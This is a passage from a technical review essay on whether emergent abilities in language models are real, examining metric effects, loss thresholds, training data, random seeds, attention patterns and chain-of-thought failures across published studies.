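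Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement isn't progress on the questions, although it looks like the hidden progress that Schaeffer and colleagues would predict. They compare two models that ignore the question. One always gives option A a probability of 1, and the other gives each of the four options 0.25. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the options, the first has a Brier score of 1.5 and the second 0.75. Lower scores are better, so the second model scores twice as well without being any more able to answer the questions. They therefore treat 0.75 as the baseline for guessing and disregard any improvement that happens while the score is still above it.

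A little algebra supports them. Multiplying out the squares in the Brier score gives

Brier score = 1 + S − 2P

where P is the average probability of the correct option and S is the average sum of the squared probabilities of all the options. S is 1 for a model that is certain of its choice and 0.25 for one that spreads its probability evenly over four. If P stays at 0.25, the Brier score can fall only because S does, which means that the model has become less confident in its guesses. On these two tests the argument holds.

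The argument depends on accuracy and P both being at chance, because a Brier score above 0.75 doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing. A model that is always certain and is right 40% of the time scores 1.2, even though its accuracy is above chance. Averages can also hide progress on some questions if a decline on others cancels it out, as Wu and Lo found on MMLU with a different set of models.

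The same reasoning weakens one of the mirage paper's results. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the jumps on several BIG-Bench tasks disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that the published scores were divided by the number of options, because one would otherwise be implausibly low. In that case, guessing would score 0.25 on the tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five. Only the largest model did better than that, so most of the smooth improvement occurred among models that did no better than guessing.

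Du and colleagues scored GSM8K only by exact match, so errors that compound across the steps of a solution could still produce the bend there. Their case against the metric explanation is therefore good for exam questions but incomplete for chain-of-thought reasoning.

### Emergence defined by loss

On the strength of these results, Du and colleagues rewrote the definition by Wei, Tay and colleagues. An ability is emergent in their sense if it is absent from models with higher pre-training loss and present in models with lower loss. They describe performance above guessing as

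performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where η is the threshold and f rises as the loss L falls. For models trained on the same number of tokens, they combine this with a scaling law for loss, L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, in which N₀ and α are constants. The ability then appears in models with at least

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. This recovers the thresholds in model size that Wei, Tay and colleagues reported, as a consequence of the threshold in loss. It also explains why they move. More training text lowers L∞, the loss that an unlimited number of parameters would reach on that amount of text, so a smaller model is enough. If L∞ is above η, no model size is enough.

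The formula sets performance to exactly zero when loss is above the threshold, which no finite test can confirm. The definition also doesn't make new abilities easier to predict, because someone who has only seen models with loss above the threshold doesn't know where it is. Du and colleagues accept this and add that there may be no further turning points at larger scales.

### What the number 2.2 can and can't tell

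A loss of 2.2 means that the model gives the actual next token a geometric mean probability of about 11%. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves fewer but harder predictions, so the loss per token goes up even if the model understands the text equally well. The loss also depends on the training text, because computer code is more predictable than conversation. Du and colleagues say that losses from different corpora aren't directly comparable and suggest measuring all models on one public text, with a correction for vocabulary size. Until someone does that for the 2022 models, nobody can check whether multi-step reasoning emerged in LaMDA and PaLM at the same loss.

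Four tests share a threshold, which is surprising because they are so different. MMLU mostly requires knowledge, while GSM8K requires calculation in several steps, and the answers take different forms. Learning to use the examples in the prompt doesn't seem to explain the threshold, since RACE also consists of multiple-choice questions with solved examples, and scores on it rose from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that the four tests are harder, which may be true but doesn't explain why their thresholds coincide. The thresholds may also be further apart than they appear, because only three long training runs were available to locate them.

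Berti and colleagues object that the evidence is a correlation and that loss and ability probably share a common cause. They cite a possible mechanism from Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large amount of web text. Below a certain share of biographies, models learned almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share, the number they learned rose sharply, and the loss also changed sharply.

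Their explanation is that a network has limited capacity, and training directs it to where it lowers the loss most. Suppose the loss on web text falls with model size M as A × M^(−α) + C. A little extra capacity then lowers that loss by an amount proportional to M^(−(α+1)). The model learns a rare fact once storing it would lower the loss by more than that, so the minimum frequency at which a fact is learned falls as the model grows, also in proportion to M^(−(α+1)). This convincingly explains how a smooth fall in loss can produce sudden learning. But it predicts a different threshold for each level of frequency, so it doesn't explain why exam questions and math problems should become solvable together.

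### When the training data differ

If loss determines ability, two models with equal loss should be equally able even if they were trained on different text. Du and colleagues did not claim this, and most later evidence is against it.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 saved copies of models, changing one feature of the training at a time. Changing the data had by far the largest effect on the relationship between loss on general text and loss on the correct answers to test questions. The table shows the average losses for two small models, Llama (a standard transformer) and Mamba (a different kind of network). Each was trained separately on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, and on C4, a broader collection.

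| Model | Training text | Loss on general text | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 417M | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Llama 417M | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Mamba 421M | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| Mamba 421M | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |

The two Llama models predict general text equally well, but the one trained on educational pages has a much lower loss on correct answers, 2.24 against 5.33 on MMLU. Changing the network made far less difference than changing the training text. However, these models took only about 2 × 10^19 FLOPs to train, hundreds of times less than the scale in dispute, and the tests contained no math word problems. The loss on correct answers can also fall without a model getting better at telling them from wrong ones.

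The 2022 reasoning results may show the same problem. The formula from Hoffmann and colleagues predicts almost the same loss for LaMDA 137B (1.96) and PaLM 62B (1.97), but PaLM 62B solved about twice as many GSM8K problems with chain-of-thought prompting. Differences in training text or design could explain this, but nobody has measured the two models' losses on the same text.

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, directly challenge Du and colleagues. They took Meta and Google models trained mainly on English and trained them further on another language, with or without 20% English mixed in. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 in Basque, perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, was 2.82 with English and 2.79 without. Accuracy on Basque multiple-choice questions was 42.5% with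 English and 35.2% without, so the model with the slightly lower loss scored seven points worse.

The model trained without English partly lost the ability to learn from examples in the prompt. On simple puzzles without words, such as picking the largest of three numbers, its score fell from 49% to 29%, while the model trained with English scored 48%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, most of this damage happened in the first few steps of the extra training. Including English for only the first tenth of the training prevented the loss of accuracy in Basque.

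This is a clear case of equal loss with unequal ability, but the setting is unusual. Elhady and colleagues measured loss only on Basque text, and that loss reveals little about a skill the models had acquired from English. The effect also depended on the starting model and was under one point for Llama 3.1. Du and colleagues trained each model from scratch on one mixture, so their models had no earlier skill to forget.

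Other work shows that pre-training data affect reasoning, but it doesn't compare models at equal loss. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), a model that saw a larger and more varied set of reasoning examples during pre-training scored nine points higher on average than one that saw a smaller set, with the largest gains in math, science and code. The two models probably also differed in loss. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), which studied models with under a billion parameters, removed one source of training text at a time and tracked the loss on separate collections of code, math and general knowledge. A threshold in the loss on mathematical text might hold across training corpora better than one in the average loss over all text, but these experiments didn't test for one.

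### When the data are the same

Even when models are trained on the same corpus, those with equal loss don't always reason equally well. Du and colleagues had left open whether their result held for mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and passes each token through only a few of them. Such a model can have a huge number of parameters but use only a small fraction of them on each token.

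In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained families of mixture-of-experts models on the same 125 billion tokens, varying the number of experts per layer from 8 to 256 and the number used per token from 2 to 16. Adding experts always lowered the pre-training loss. Scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag improved as the loss fell, as Du and colleagues would expect. GSM8K scores improved only up to a point, after which adding experts still lowered the loss but made the model worse at math. Among models with the same loss, those that used more experts per token did better on GSM8K.

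Nakamura and colleagues suggest that remembering facts mainly takes storage, which extra experts provide, while reasoning takes computation on each token and enough training text for each parameter. The drop in GSM8K scores remained when they fine-tuned the models with reinforcement learning and when they took the most common of 128 answers to each question. The models were small by current standards, and a larger corpus might change the best number of experts, but the result is a counterexample to the idea that loss alone determines reasoning. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that network design hardly mattered, but they did not test mixture-of-experts models or math problems.

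Training settings can also affect how well a model reasons at a given pre-training loss. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. In three of five groups, with half a billion to a billion parameters, some models with similar pre-training loss differed in chain-of-thought accuracy after fine-tuning. In some cases the model with the lower loss reasoned worse. These results don't contradict the curves from Du and colleagues, who had responded to earlier findings of this kind by limiting their claim to models prompted without further training. But they make it risky to use a base model's loss to judge how well it will reason after further training.

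## The case that chance in training produces the jump

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting parameters and the order in which it reads its text, produce different models. The explanations so far leave out this variation and treat a model's score as determined by its size, data or loss. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that near a threshold, models that differ only in seed split into those that learn a skill and those that don't, with few in between. Such a distribution is called bimodal because it has two peaks. Scale gradually raises the share of runs that succeed, but researchers usually train only one model per size and so can't see that share.

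### How a gradual change can look like a cliff

Suppose a training run that learns a skill scores 80% on a test and one that doesn't scores 0%. Suppose also that, at four increasing model sizes, 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of runs learn the skill.

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average over many runs | Most common score | One possible set of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
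| 2 | 30% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 48% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 90% | 72% | 80% | 80% |

The average rises steadily with size, but the single runs in the last column jump from 0% to 80% in one step. Such a jump is quite likely. The probability of two failures followed by two successes is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 34%. The jump could also come one size earlier (15%) or one size later (23%). In total, about 71% of such curves would jump once and stay at 80%, and different laboratories would find the jump at different sizes.

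In another 25% of cases, a larger model would fail after a smaller one had succeeded. A fixed critical scale wouldn't allow this, so reversals can distinguish the two explanations. Zhao and colleagues point out that the curves for some BIG-Bench tasks go up and down as models grow, but tests with few questions can produce the same pattern, so this is only weak evidence.

### Two hundred runs at each size

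Zhao and colleagues measured the share of successes directly by training small transformers to add, with 200 seeds for each network size. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40. The networks wrote their answers from the last digit to the first, the order in which people carry, and markers in the text showed which digits belonged together. A network that had learned a general procedure for addition should have solved the longer sums.

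At many network sizes, the accuracies formed one group near the bottom of the range and another near the top. As the networks grew, the most common accuracy jumped from the low group to the high one, while the average rose more smoothly. The researchers also counted every run above 20% accuracy as a success. Around the jump, both the share of successful runs and their average accuracy rose gradually.

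The most common score of a distribution with two peaks has to jump when the second peak overtakes the first, even if the difference in height is tiny. A single run doesn't have to follow it. When the peaks are about equally high, the result of one run is close to a coin toss. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which networks count from one number to another. With 250 seeds per size, they could pick out one seed whose curve was nearly a cliff and another whose curve was nearly a straight line. (Using the same seed at each size doesn't connect the networks, because networks of different sizes start from unrelated weights.)

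Chance doesn't explain every sudden change. The smallest networks never generalised to longer sums, whatever the seed. The first highly successful runs appeared at 3 layers when the researchers varied depth, and at 2 attention heads (parallel parts of a layer's attention operation) per layer when they varied width. These runs formed a separate group as soon as they appeared, rather than gradually diverging from the others. Zhao and colleagues interpret this onset as the minimum capacity for the task, well below the size at which most runs succeed. The exact onset is uncertain because the paper's appendix lists 2-layer networks among the most clearly bimodal.

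As the researchers widened the networks, average accuracy on the counting task first fell and then rose. The average among runs that scored above 50% rose throughout, so the dip came from a fall in the share of runs that reached that score. Wu and Lo found U-shaped curves by sorting questions by difficulty, but a change in the share of successful runs can also produce one.

### Bimodality under a continuous metric

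The addition scores came from exact match, so Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation could apply to them too. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer:

error = average over test sums of (largest loss on any token of the answer)

This metric changes gradually with the network's probabilities. The network also received the correct earlier digits before predicting each new one, so an early mistake couldn't cause errors in later digits. The runs still fell into two groups.

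This is good evidence that the right-or-wrong cutoff didn't create the groups, but the choice of the largest loss still matters. Wrong digits were rare even in failed runs, so Zhao and colleagues used the worst token because an average over all tokens would have hidden the failures. A metric that gives credit for each correct digit might therefore make the groups look much closer together. The networks did differ in whether they could finish a long sum, but the difference may have been only a few digits.

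### MMLU and the format of an answer

Training a large model hundreds of times costs too much, so for MMLU the researchers instead started from two small existing Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU training questions. They repeated this with 80 different sets of random values. The extra training did not restore the models' original MMLU scores.

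With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored near 0%. With 10%, the copies split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or more. With more than 20%, all of them scored around or above 25%. The larger model had no group near 0% with the 10% mixture.

Guessing gives 25% on this test, so the models in the low group, which scored near zero, were failing to produce a valid choice rather than choosing wrong options. The models in the upper group had relearned the format, and those well above 25% had also recovered some knowledge. The gap between the groups therefore reflects whether a model could answer in the required form, regardless of what it knew about anatomy or law.

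The loss on the MMLU answers was bimodal as well, and a statistical test rejected a single peak for the smaller model with the 10% mixture (p < 0.001). The general training loss had one smooth peak across the 80 seeds. This is hard to reconcile with the view that pre-training loss determines when a skill appears, because runs with similar loss on the training text fell into different groups on MMLU.

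The comparison between the two sizes is less well controlled, because the smaller model went through its data twice and the larger one five times. Longer training may therefore account for some of the larger model's reliability. The appendix also gives 20 seeds instead of 80 for the larger model's runs with different mixtures.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, found a similar effect of format in models that they trained from scratch. Ten models with 7 billion parameters averaged 25.9% on MMLU when they had to pick a letter from A to D. The same models averaged 37.5% when the test compared the probabilities of the answer texts instead. They could often favour the right answer but couldn't connect it to its letter. After about 800 billion tokens, or roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOPs, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture suddenly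 improved on the letter version, in both its accuracy and the probability it gave the correct answer. This amount of compute is within the gap where the MMLU scores of 2022 rose above chance, so part of that rise may have been models learning to use the letters.

Zhao and colleagues also trained language models from scratch to turn statements into questions, again with 80 seeds per setting. The training examples fitted two rules, either moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main clause's auxiliary verb. The rules gave different answers only on the test sentences. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the wrong rule moves "doesn't" to the front. Most 3-layer models scored around 70%, following neither rule consistently. With 6 layers, most scored 100% but some scored 0%, so the extra layers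 made the models more consistent, including those that had learned the wrong rule.

### What changes inside a model

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated why a training run succeeds, using Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Each of the five model sizes has ten runs with different random seeds, with checkpoints saved throughout training.

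For each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the head takes from each position. Early in training they are spread fairly evenly. In a sparse pattern, nearly all the weight falls on a few positions.

Suppose a model reads 4 7 2 9 4 7 2 and should continue with 9. One attention head attends from each token to the one before it and records at the 9's position that the previous token was a 2. At the final 2, a head in a later layer attends to the position with that record and copies the 9. Researchers call this second head an induction head. Neither head helps much with this task without the other.

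Baherwani and colleagues trained models on a copying task of this kind and counted it as solved if the model ranked the correct next token as most probable. All the runs with 160 or 410 million parameters had solved it by the end of training, while some of the smaller ones never did. Runs with different seeds solved it at different times, and larger models solved it earlier on average. This connects jumps during training with jumps across scale. If larger models tend to learn a skill sooner, but each run's timing is partly luck, the share of runs that have learned it by a fixed end point will rise with model size, as in the table above.

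In one 410-million-parameter run, the probability of the correct token stayed near zero for most of training, then jumped to about 0.6. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention weights from a model saved just after such a jump into the version saved just before it, leaving the earlier version otherwise unchanged. The earlier version then gave the correct token a much higher probability. According to their companion post, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), two attention heads were enough to recover most of the improvement on the copying task. They found similar results for completing a numbered list, repeating an earlier phrase and working out which person receives something in a sentence, with the effect spread over up to 16 heads.

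This is stronger evidence than a match in timing, because the researchers changed the attention weights and saw the ability appear. They chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, which made a positive result more likely. But experiments on artificial tasks, where the right pattern is known in advance, support the same conclusion. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) had already identified slow learning of attention patterns as a bottleneck in small transformers and shown that changing the attention directly alters how long the plateau lasts.

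### Why the right pattern arrives suddenly

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo et al., 2025) explains the delay with a simplified model that can be solved on paper. The model reads T tokens, only one of which matters, and has to learn both which token to attend to and what to do with it. At first it gives each token a weight of 1/T, so with 512 tokens the important one gets about 0.2%, and the signal for learning what to do with it is weak. Until the model has learned some of what to do, training doesn't push it to favor one token over another. Once both have improved a little, each speeds up the other, and the loss drops sharply.

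In simulations, the length of the flat stretch closely followed

plateau length ≈ 1.51 × T^0.99 × d^0.49 / B^0.99

where d is the number of dimensions in each token's representation and B is the number of times the important token appears. Doubling the length of the text roughly doubles the wait, and repeating the important token twice roughly halves it. In a more realistic two-layer transformer the exponents were different, but longer texts still delayed the jump and repetition still brought it forward.

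Baherwani and colleagues found the same kind of delay on a version of the sparse parity task in which each output is the parity of its own set of input bits. When they nudged the attention weights towards the right bits, the flat stretch disappeared. Patterns were hardest to learn when about half the bits mattered. This suggests that learning involves a search through possible sets of bits, since there are 560 ways to choose 3 bits from 16 but 12,870 ways to choose 8. More attention heads helped, even when each head was made smaller to keep the total width the same. The companion post compares heads to lottery tickets, since each one is another chance to find the pattern. This would explain why larger models succeed more often, but nobody has shown that the larger Pythia models do so because they have more heads rather than because of some other difference in size.

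The timing may also be less random than these results suggest. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that induction heads formed at nearly the same point across three seeds in each of six training setups, and that a formula using batch size and text length predicted that point well. Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested one prompt per task. They found that performance on different prompts for the same task often jumped at different times, so average performance over many prompts would rise less sharply.

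### How much of the 2022 pattern could be luck

Zhao and colleagues agree with Wei, Tay and colleagues that some jumps are real and that a skill can require a minimum capacity, but they argue that the size at which a single curve jumps doesn't have to be that minimum. They also agree with Schaeffer and colleagues that a smoothly changing quantity can underlie a jump, but they identify that quantity as the probability of success across runs. A continuous metric won't necessarily smooth an individual model's curve.

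Seeds seem to have little effect on average scores on ordinary tests. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) introduced most of the Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues later used. Average accuracy was similar across seeds at each size, and only two of the fifty runs stood out, both with sudden spikes in their training loss. Yet models with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers. An average over many questions can be stable even if each run has learned somewhat different things, which may reconcile the two studies. Every model scored at chance on the harder tests, so those scores couldn't reveal any split.

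Some failures don't depend on the seed. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, about 8 × 10^20 FLOPs. Changing the seed could move test accuracy by 2 to 4 points, but every model could only guess on a simple two-step task. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said which of three others was born in the same year as each, and asked for the second group's birth years. Allen-Zhu suggests that luck matters more when the training data skip a level of difficulty, so that a model has to learn three-step problems without having seen two-step ones.

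The closest repeated runs to the disputed scale are the ten 7-billion-parameter models from Madaan and colleagues. They were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. Each took about 9 × 10^21 FLOPs to train, just under the 10^22 threshold. Their final MMLU scores had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, so none had risen clearly above chance. On GSM8K they averaged 4.1%, again with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. These results make it unlikely that half of such models would succeed at this scale, but they don't rule out that some would succeed and others fail. Even if 26% succeeded, ten runs would contain no success about one time in twenty.

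The 2022 chain-of-thought results also limit how much luck can explain. All five models with more than 60 billion parameters gained on GSM8K from worked steps, which would happen only 3% of the time if each had an even chance of gaining. Chance could have shifted the point at which worked steps began to help within a family, but it can't easily explain why small models lost points and large ones gained in all three families. The large models' scores with worked steps ranged from 8.2% to 56.9% and don't form two obvious groups, although one run per model is too few to tell whether such groups exist.

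No one has repeated the training runs of LaMDA, PaLM or GPT-3 with different seeds. The direct evidence for bimodality comes from small networks on artificial tasks and from Qwen models with a few layers replaced. The largest Pythia model in the attention study took about 7 × 10^20 FLOPs to train, and the study's tasks were far simpler than a math word problem. Training GPT-3 13B twenty times would take about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOPs, about 1.5 times the compute used to train the largest GPT-3, and would test only one model size.

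## Do small models lack the reasoning or only the ability to write it out?

A small model can fail a word problem because it reasons wrongly or because it never produces an answer that a scoring program can read. The 2022 tests counted both as errors. The difference matters for the threshold because a little extra training may be enough to teach a small model to finish its answers, while overcoming an inability to reason might take far more compute. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much each kind of failure contributed.

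### Scores below guessing

Multiple-choice tests can show that a model often fails to answer, because a model that always picks an option gets some questions right by luck. AQuA's questions have five options, so guessing gives 20%. Wei, Wang and colleagues measured 8.3% for LaMDA 420M with chain-of-thought prompting, more than four standard errors below guessing. The model could have consistently preferred wrong options, but it more likely chose no option on many questions. If the answers it did give were guesses, it answered about 42% of the questions.

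The effect is even stronger on StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water. GPT-3 350M scored 20.6% with standard prompting and 0.9% with chain-of-thought prompting, while guessing gives about 50%. If its readable answers were right about half the time, it gave one to about 41% of the questions without worked steps and to about 2% with them. So this model already had trouble answering in the right form, and worked steps made this much worse. Small models often repeated themselves or wrote reasoning that never arrived at an answer.

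Missing answers are harder to detect on GSM8K because guessing scores close to zero anyway, but they can be estimated roughly from AQuA scores. If small models only guess on AQuA with either prompt, dividing their score with worked steps by their standard score shows how much rarer readable answers became with that prompt. Multiplying the standard GSM8K score by this ratio gives the expected score if missing answers were the only harm.

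| Model | AQuA, standard → chain of thought (%) | Ratio | GSM8K, standard (%) | Expected with chain of thought (%) | Actual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 350M | 18.1 → 8.7 | 0.48 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| LaMDA 420M | 23.5 → 8.3 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-3 1.3B | 12.6 → 4.3 | 0.34 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| LaMDA 2B | 22.9 → 17.7 | 0.77 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 15.4 → 13.4 | 0.87 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
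| LaMDA 8B | 22.8 → 18.6 | 0.82 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

By this estimate, missing answers explain at least two thirds of the drop for the three smallest models but only about a third for GPT-3 6.7B and LaMDA 8B. Wrong steps seem to explain more of the drop in models closer to the crossover. The estimate is crude because the two tests used different examples in their prompts and AQuA has only 254 questions.

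Large models also sometimes lost points at the final step. One commonsense question asks what you wait alongside in a reception area. LaMDA 137B correctly reasoned that the answer was people, option (d), but then answered (e).

### Mistakes inside the steps

Small models sometimes fail even when they write a readable answer. In the coin-flip task, a coin starts heads up, each of two people either flips it or doesn't, and the model must answer whether it is still heads up. The examples in the prompt show the whole method, so the model only has to repeat it with new names. With worked steps, LaMDA 8B scored 55.5%, barely better than guessing, while LaMDA 137B scored 99.6%. To score 55.5%, the 8B model must have given a readable answer to most questions, so it was getting the procedure wrong.

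Weak arithmetic was another cause. Wei, Wang and colleagues used a Python program to calculate the results of the equations that models had written. The table shows the effect on UL2, the 20-billion-parameter model that gained almost nothing from worked steps on GSM8K.

| Prompt for UL2 | GSM8K (%) | SVAMP (%) | ASDiv (%) | MAWPS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.1 | 10.1 | 16.0 | 16.6 |
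| Chain of thought | 4.4 | 12.5 | 16.9 | 19.1 |
| Chain of thought with calculator | 6.9 | 28.3 | 34.3 | 42.7 |

On the three easier sets, the calculator roughly doubled UL2's score, so the model had often set up the right calculation but made an arithmetic error. Even with the calculator, UL2 failed more than nine in ten GSM8K problems, so most of its equations there were wrong. PaLM 540B gained only 1.7 points on GSM8K from the calculator.

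The researchers read 50 of LaMDA 137B's incorrect GSM8K solutions. Four would have been correct with a calculator. Eight had the right wording but a wrong number in an equation. For example, one multiplied 15 hours a week by a wage of $30 to get the hours worked in a year. Eleven left out one step. The other 27 needed substantial rewriting, usually because the model had misunderstood the question.

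"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" examines 45 errors by PaLM 62B and checks whether PaLM 540B made them too. It attributes 20 to misunderstanding the question, 18 to a missing step and 7 to other causes, such as repetition or invented facts. In one problem, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while PaLM 540B converted the length to 48 inches and got 8. In another, a $40 grocery bill rises by a 25% fee, a $3 delivery charge and a $4 tip. PaLM 62B left out the tip and answered $53 instead of $57.

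According to the paper, the larger model fixed a substantial portion of the errors in all three categories. The GSM8K scores set a minimum for the overall share of errors fixed. PaLM 62B solved 29.9% of the problems and PaLM 540B solved 56.9%. The share is smallest if PaLM 540B solved every problem that PaLM 62B did, and in that case it also solved 27 of the 70.1 percentage points that PaLM 62B missed. That is about 38%, or 17 errors out of 45.

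This is evidence that scale improved comprehension and planning as well as arithmetic. But PaLM 62B and LaMDA 137B both gained from worked steps, so their errors may differ from the ones that made smaller models do worse with those steps. The paper has no similar count of errors for the small models and describes their reasoning only as "fluent but illogical".

A failed prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability either. Two members of the team couldn't write worked examples that got models to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote a set that worked perfectly.

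### When written steps pay off

Both kinds of failure fit into one condition. Suppose that a solution has k steps, that step i succeeds with probability sᵢ once the earlier ones have, and that the model ends with a readable answer with probability q. Worked steps then raise the score if

q × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ > d

where d is the accuracy of direct answers. The condition ignores the rare cases in which two mistakes cancel out.

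LaMDA 420M, a small model, scored 2.6% on GSM8K when answering directly and 0.4% when writing out its steps. The AQuA ratio suggests that it finished about 35% of its written-out answers (q ≈ 0.35). If every problem takes four equally hard steps, it got about 33% of steps right and needed 52% to match its direct accuracy. If it had always finished its answers, it would still have needed 40%, so learning to answer in the right form would have reduced the harm from writing out steps without making them useful.

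For PaLM 540B, q was probably close to 1. The model scored 17.9% when answering directly, which implies 65% accuracy per step, and 56.9% when writing out its steps, which implies 87%.

The condition also explains why writing out steps can lower large models' scores on easier questions. These models already answer many such questions correctly when they answer directly, so each written step must be more accurate to match that score. GPT-3 175B answered 79.5% of the CSQA commonsense questions correctly without worked steps, so a two-step chain would have needed about 89% accuracy at each step to match it. With worked steps, GPT-3's score fell to 73.5%. Codex dropped from 82.3% to 77.9% on the same test.

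The small models' direct scores may not reflect much reasoning. LaMDA's GSM8K score with standard prompting hardly changed between 420 million and 8 billion parameters. If many of the small models' correct answers were lucky guesses at a plausible number, writing out the steps may have lowered scores mainly by replacing guesses with bad calculations.

### Training moves the crossover

Examples in a prompt teach a model only weakly, because they leave its parameters unchanged. Further training can do more, but only some kinds help. The smaller GPT-3 models still lost points on GSM8K after training to follow instructions, and such training made small LaMDA models worse in the results that Wei, Tay and colleagues collected. But fine-tuning on written steps for addition helped even much smaller models.

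Later developers extended this from addition to general mathematics, often through distillation, where a small model learns from a stronger model's solutions. *MobileLLM-R1* describes models from Meta with fewer than a billion parameters, pre-trained on 4.2 trillion tokens and then trained to reason. The 950-million-parameter version scored 15.5% on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students where guessing almost never works. OLMo 2 and SmolLM2, open models with about 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, scored 0.6% and 0.3%. The smallest model did best, so parameter count can't explain the difference.

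*MobileLLM-R2* (Zhao, Chang et al., 2026) reports an even larger improvement. Its 2.5-billion-parameter model was pre-trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, which took about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOPs, and scored 59.4% on the 2024 AIME. In 2022, PaLM 8B used twice as much training compute and, even with worked steps, solved only 4.1% of the much easier problems in GSM8K. PaLM 540B used about 140 times as much compute as MobileLLM-R2 and solved 56.9% of them.

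This is strong evidence that 10^22 FLOPs of pre-training can be enough for multi-step reasoning in mathematics, but that figure excludes the compute used to train the model's teachers. Llama 3 8B, which took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOPs to train, generated about 16% of the small model's pre-training text. This synthetic text links subjects, for example by explaining code in ordinary language, and adding it raised the average score across 19 tests by 1.27 points. After pre-training, the small model also learned from solutions that a teacher had rewritten, including some that continued the small model's own unfinished attempts. The researchers removed documents that overlapped with the tests, but they used scores on two other mathematics tests to help choose the training mixture, which may have favored problems of that kind.

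The same study offers a way to distinguish a missing ability from an unreliable one. It compares how often a model solves a problem in one attempt with how often at least one of 16 attempts is right:

sampling lift = pass@16 − pass@1

A large lift means that the model can produce correct solutions but usually doesn't, and further training can then make them more common. Late in pre-training, the score on single attempts kept rising while the score on 16 attempts levelled off or fell, and further training brought smaller gains. Zhao, Chang and colleagues conclude that such training improves abilities a model can already express but doesn't reliably add new ones. On tests with few possible answers, the measure would also count lucky guesses, so it is most informative for problems with free-form answers.

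Reinforcement learning has a similar limit if it rewards only correct final answers, since a model that never finds one gets no reward to learn from. Berti and colleagues describe a comparison by Sun and Wang (2025) of 1,186 models on one set of tests and 4,569 on another. Models with further training differed significantly from those with pre-training alone, but fine-tuning, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning did not differ significantly from one another. The methods may still differ in their effects, because an average over thousands of unrelated models can hide a large effect in a carefully trained one.

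### Small in parameters, large in compute

The meaning of "small" has also changed since 2022. Developers now train small models on far more text, so some have used as much compute as the large models of that time. The table estimates compute for pre-training only, using C ≈ 6 × N × D.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM-R1 360M | 0.36 billion | 4.2 trillion | 9.1 × 10^21 |
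| MobileLLM-R2 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 trillion | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| MobileLLM-R1 950M | 0.95 billion | 4.2 trillion | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| GPT-3 175B | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 |

Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B has only 0.6 billion parameters but took about as much compute to train as LaMDA 68B, the smallest LaMDA that gained from worked steps on GSM8K. Its ability to reason is therefore evidence against a threshold of 100 billion parameters, but not against one of 10^23 FLOPs. MobileLLM-R1 950M is better evidence against the compute threshold, because it matches or beats Qwen3-0.6B on several reasoning tests with less than a fifth of the compute.

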